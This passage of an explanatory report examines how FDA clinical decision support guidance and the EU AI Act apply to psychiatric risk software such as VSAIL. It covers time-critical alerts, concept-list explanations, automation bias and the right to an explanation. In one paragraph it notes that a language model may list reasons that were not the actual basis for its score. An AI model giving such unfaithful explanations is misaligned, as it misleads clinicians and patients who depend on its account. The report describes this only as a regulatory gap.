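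| Stroke or sepsis, with an alarm | Regulates as a device |

VSAIL's 30-day prediction falls between the 24-hour and 90-day examples. Its developers could argue that an alert only prompts a conversation, but it also resembles an alarm for a life-threatening condition because it warns of a possible suicide attempt. A six-month estimate of psychiatric readmission seems less urgent, unless staff use it to decide whether to discharge a patient that day. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

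### Whether a list of concepts would be enough

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose and intended users, identifying its inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the model, and giving the clinician relevant facts about the individual patient, including which information is missing. Developers may choose another approach that enables independent review.

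A list such as "previous admission +8, insomnia +6, anxiety +5" gives only part of this information. It helps with the facts about the patient, and it uses terms the clinician understands, which the FDA also asks for. But she can't tell from it whether the developers tested the model on patients like hers, how often its alarms are right, or where "insomnia" came from. In one of the FDA's examples, kidney disease software indicates whether expected information was missing from the record. A psychiatric equivalent might read: "Insomnia: nursing note, 16 days ago; no later record of sleep. Family support: nothing recorded."

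The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient. A concept bottleneck without a side channel comes closest to making this possible, whereas a language model may list reasons that were not the basis for its prediction. The FDA asks for descriptions of how well the software's recommendations performed in validation, but it does not recommend testing whether an explanation is faithful. A developer could therefore follow the FDA's guidance closely and still display a plausible list of reasons that had little to do with the score.

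The recommendations also do not require evidence that clinicians catch more mistakes with the explanation than without it, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability. This is a significant gap because the FDA bases its own reasoning on automation bias, its term for over-reliance on software. The term covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared.

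### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems whether or not a clinician can review the basis of each recommendation. As adopted, the Act treats psychiatric software as high-risk mainly if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale, or if it is used to triage patients in emergency care.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Neither article requires explanations to use concepts, attributions or any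 other format. A list of concepts could help a psychiatrist interpret a score, but she would also need the authority and the time to reject the score.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions made using an AI system a right to an explanation from the organisation that used it. The right covers uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, including emergency triage, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient sent home partly on the basis of triage software could therefore have this right, while a ward patient whose readmission score came from a medical device might not.

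These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. When Article 86 applies, a hospital will have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A printout of concept scores would not be enough, because the patient would also need to know whether the clinician had followed, questioned or overruled the score.
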